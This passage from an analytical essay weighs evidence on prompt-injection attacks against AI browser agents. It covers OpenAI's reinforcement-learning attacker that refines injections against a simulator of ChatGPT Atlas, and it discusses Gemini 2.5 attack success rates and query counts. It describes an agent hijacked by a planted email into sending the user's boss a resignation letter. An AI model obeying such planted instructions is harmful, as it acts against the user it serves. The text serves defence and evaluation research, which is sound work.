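Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop with a more powerful attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent.

Before committing to an idea, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the draft over several attempts. OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over real attackers.

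When the attacker finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritising attacks that currently work. It also uses records of these attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. In one example, a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI says its attacker can direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. A new class of attacks led OpenAI to update the agent, and it had released the update to all Atlas users by December 2025.

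The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, and no results for a new attacker against the updated agent. A test of that kind revealed the remaining weakness in Gemini 2.5. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts where possible, to check its requests for confirmation, and to give it narrow tasks.

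Outside evidence about Atlas is mostly anecdotal. When the browser launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several users had publicly demonstrated prompt injections, but these examples don't show how often such attacks succeed. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that all AI browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

### What evidence from deployed systems can show

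A successful attack is good evidence even when the developer reports it, because it shows that a harmful text exists and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weakness. Google DeepMind's 94.6% figure is therefore more convincing than a developer's claim that attacks rarely succeed.

A reported improvement depends on the quality of the attacker, which outsiders usually cannot check. Companies have good reason to keep working attacks private, because criminals could use them before users are protected. Published attacks would also become another fixed set that later models could learn to resist. But when the attacks are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's search has settled on a few familiar tricks.

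Nasr and colleagues' experiments come closest to an outside check on the Gemini loop. Their search succeeded in all 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, using a median of 13 queries. The developers' figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same generation, and the two studies count successes differently. The check is also not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both studies.

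Tests of the model alone can also overstate the danger to users. Shi and colleagues point out that the public version of Gemini has further safeguards, which lower the success rate of attacks. Real attackers may have fewer attempts than testers, and a company can watch for suspicious activity. But a low number of reported harms would be weak evidence of robustness if victims do not notice attacks or nobody has yet tried hard.

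Both companies aim to make attacks more difficult and expensive, which is more realistic than making them impossible. The published query counts do not yet show that attacks have become harder. Five combinations of tool and attack still worked on Gemini 2.5. Compared with Gemini 2.0, finding the best text took fewer queries for three of them, the same number for one, and more for one. These counts are only a rough guide to the effort required, because the texts had different success rates. A better measure would be the number of queries needed to reach a fixed success rate against each new version, which a company could publish without revealing the attacks.
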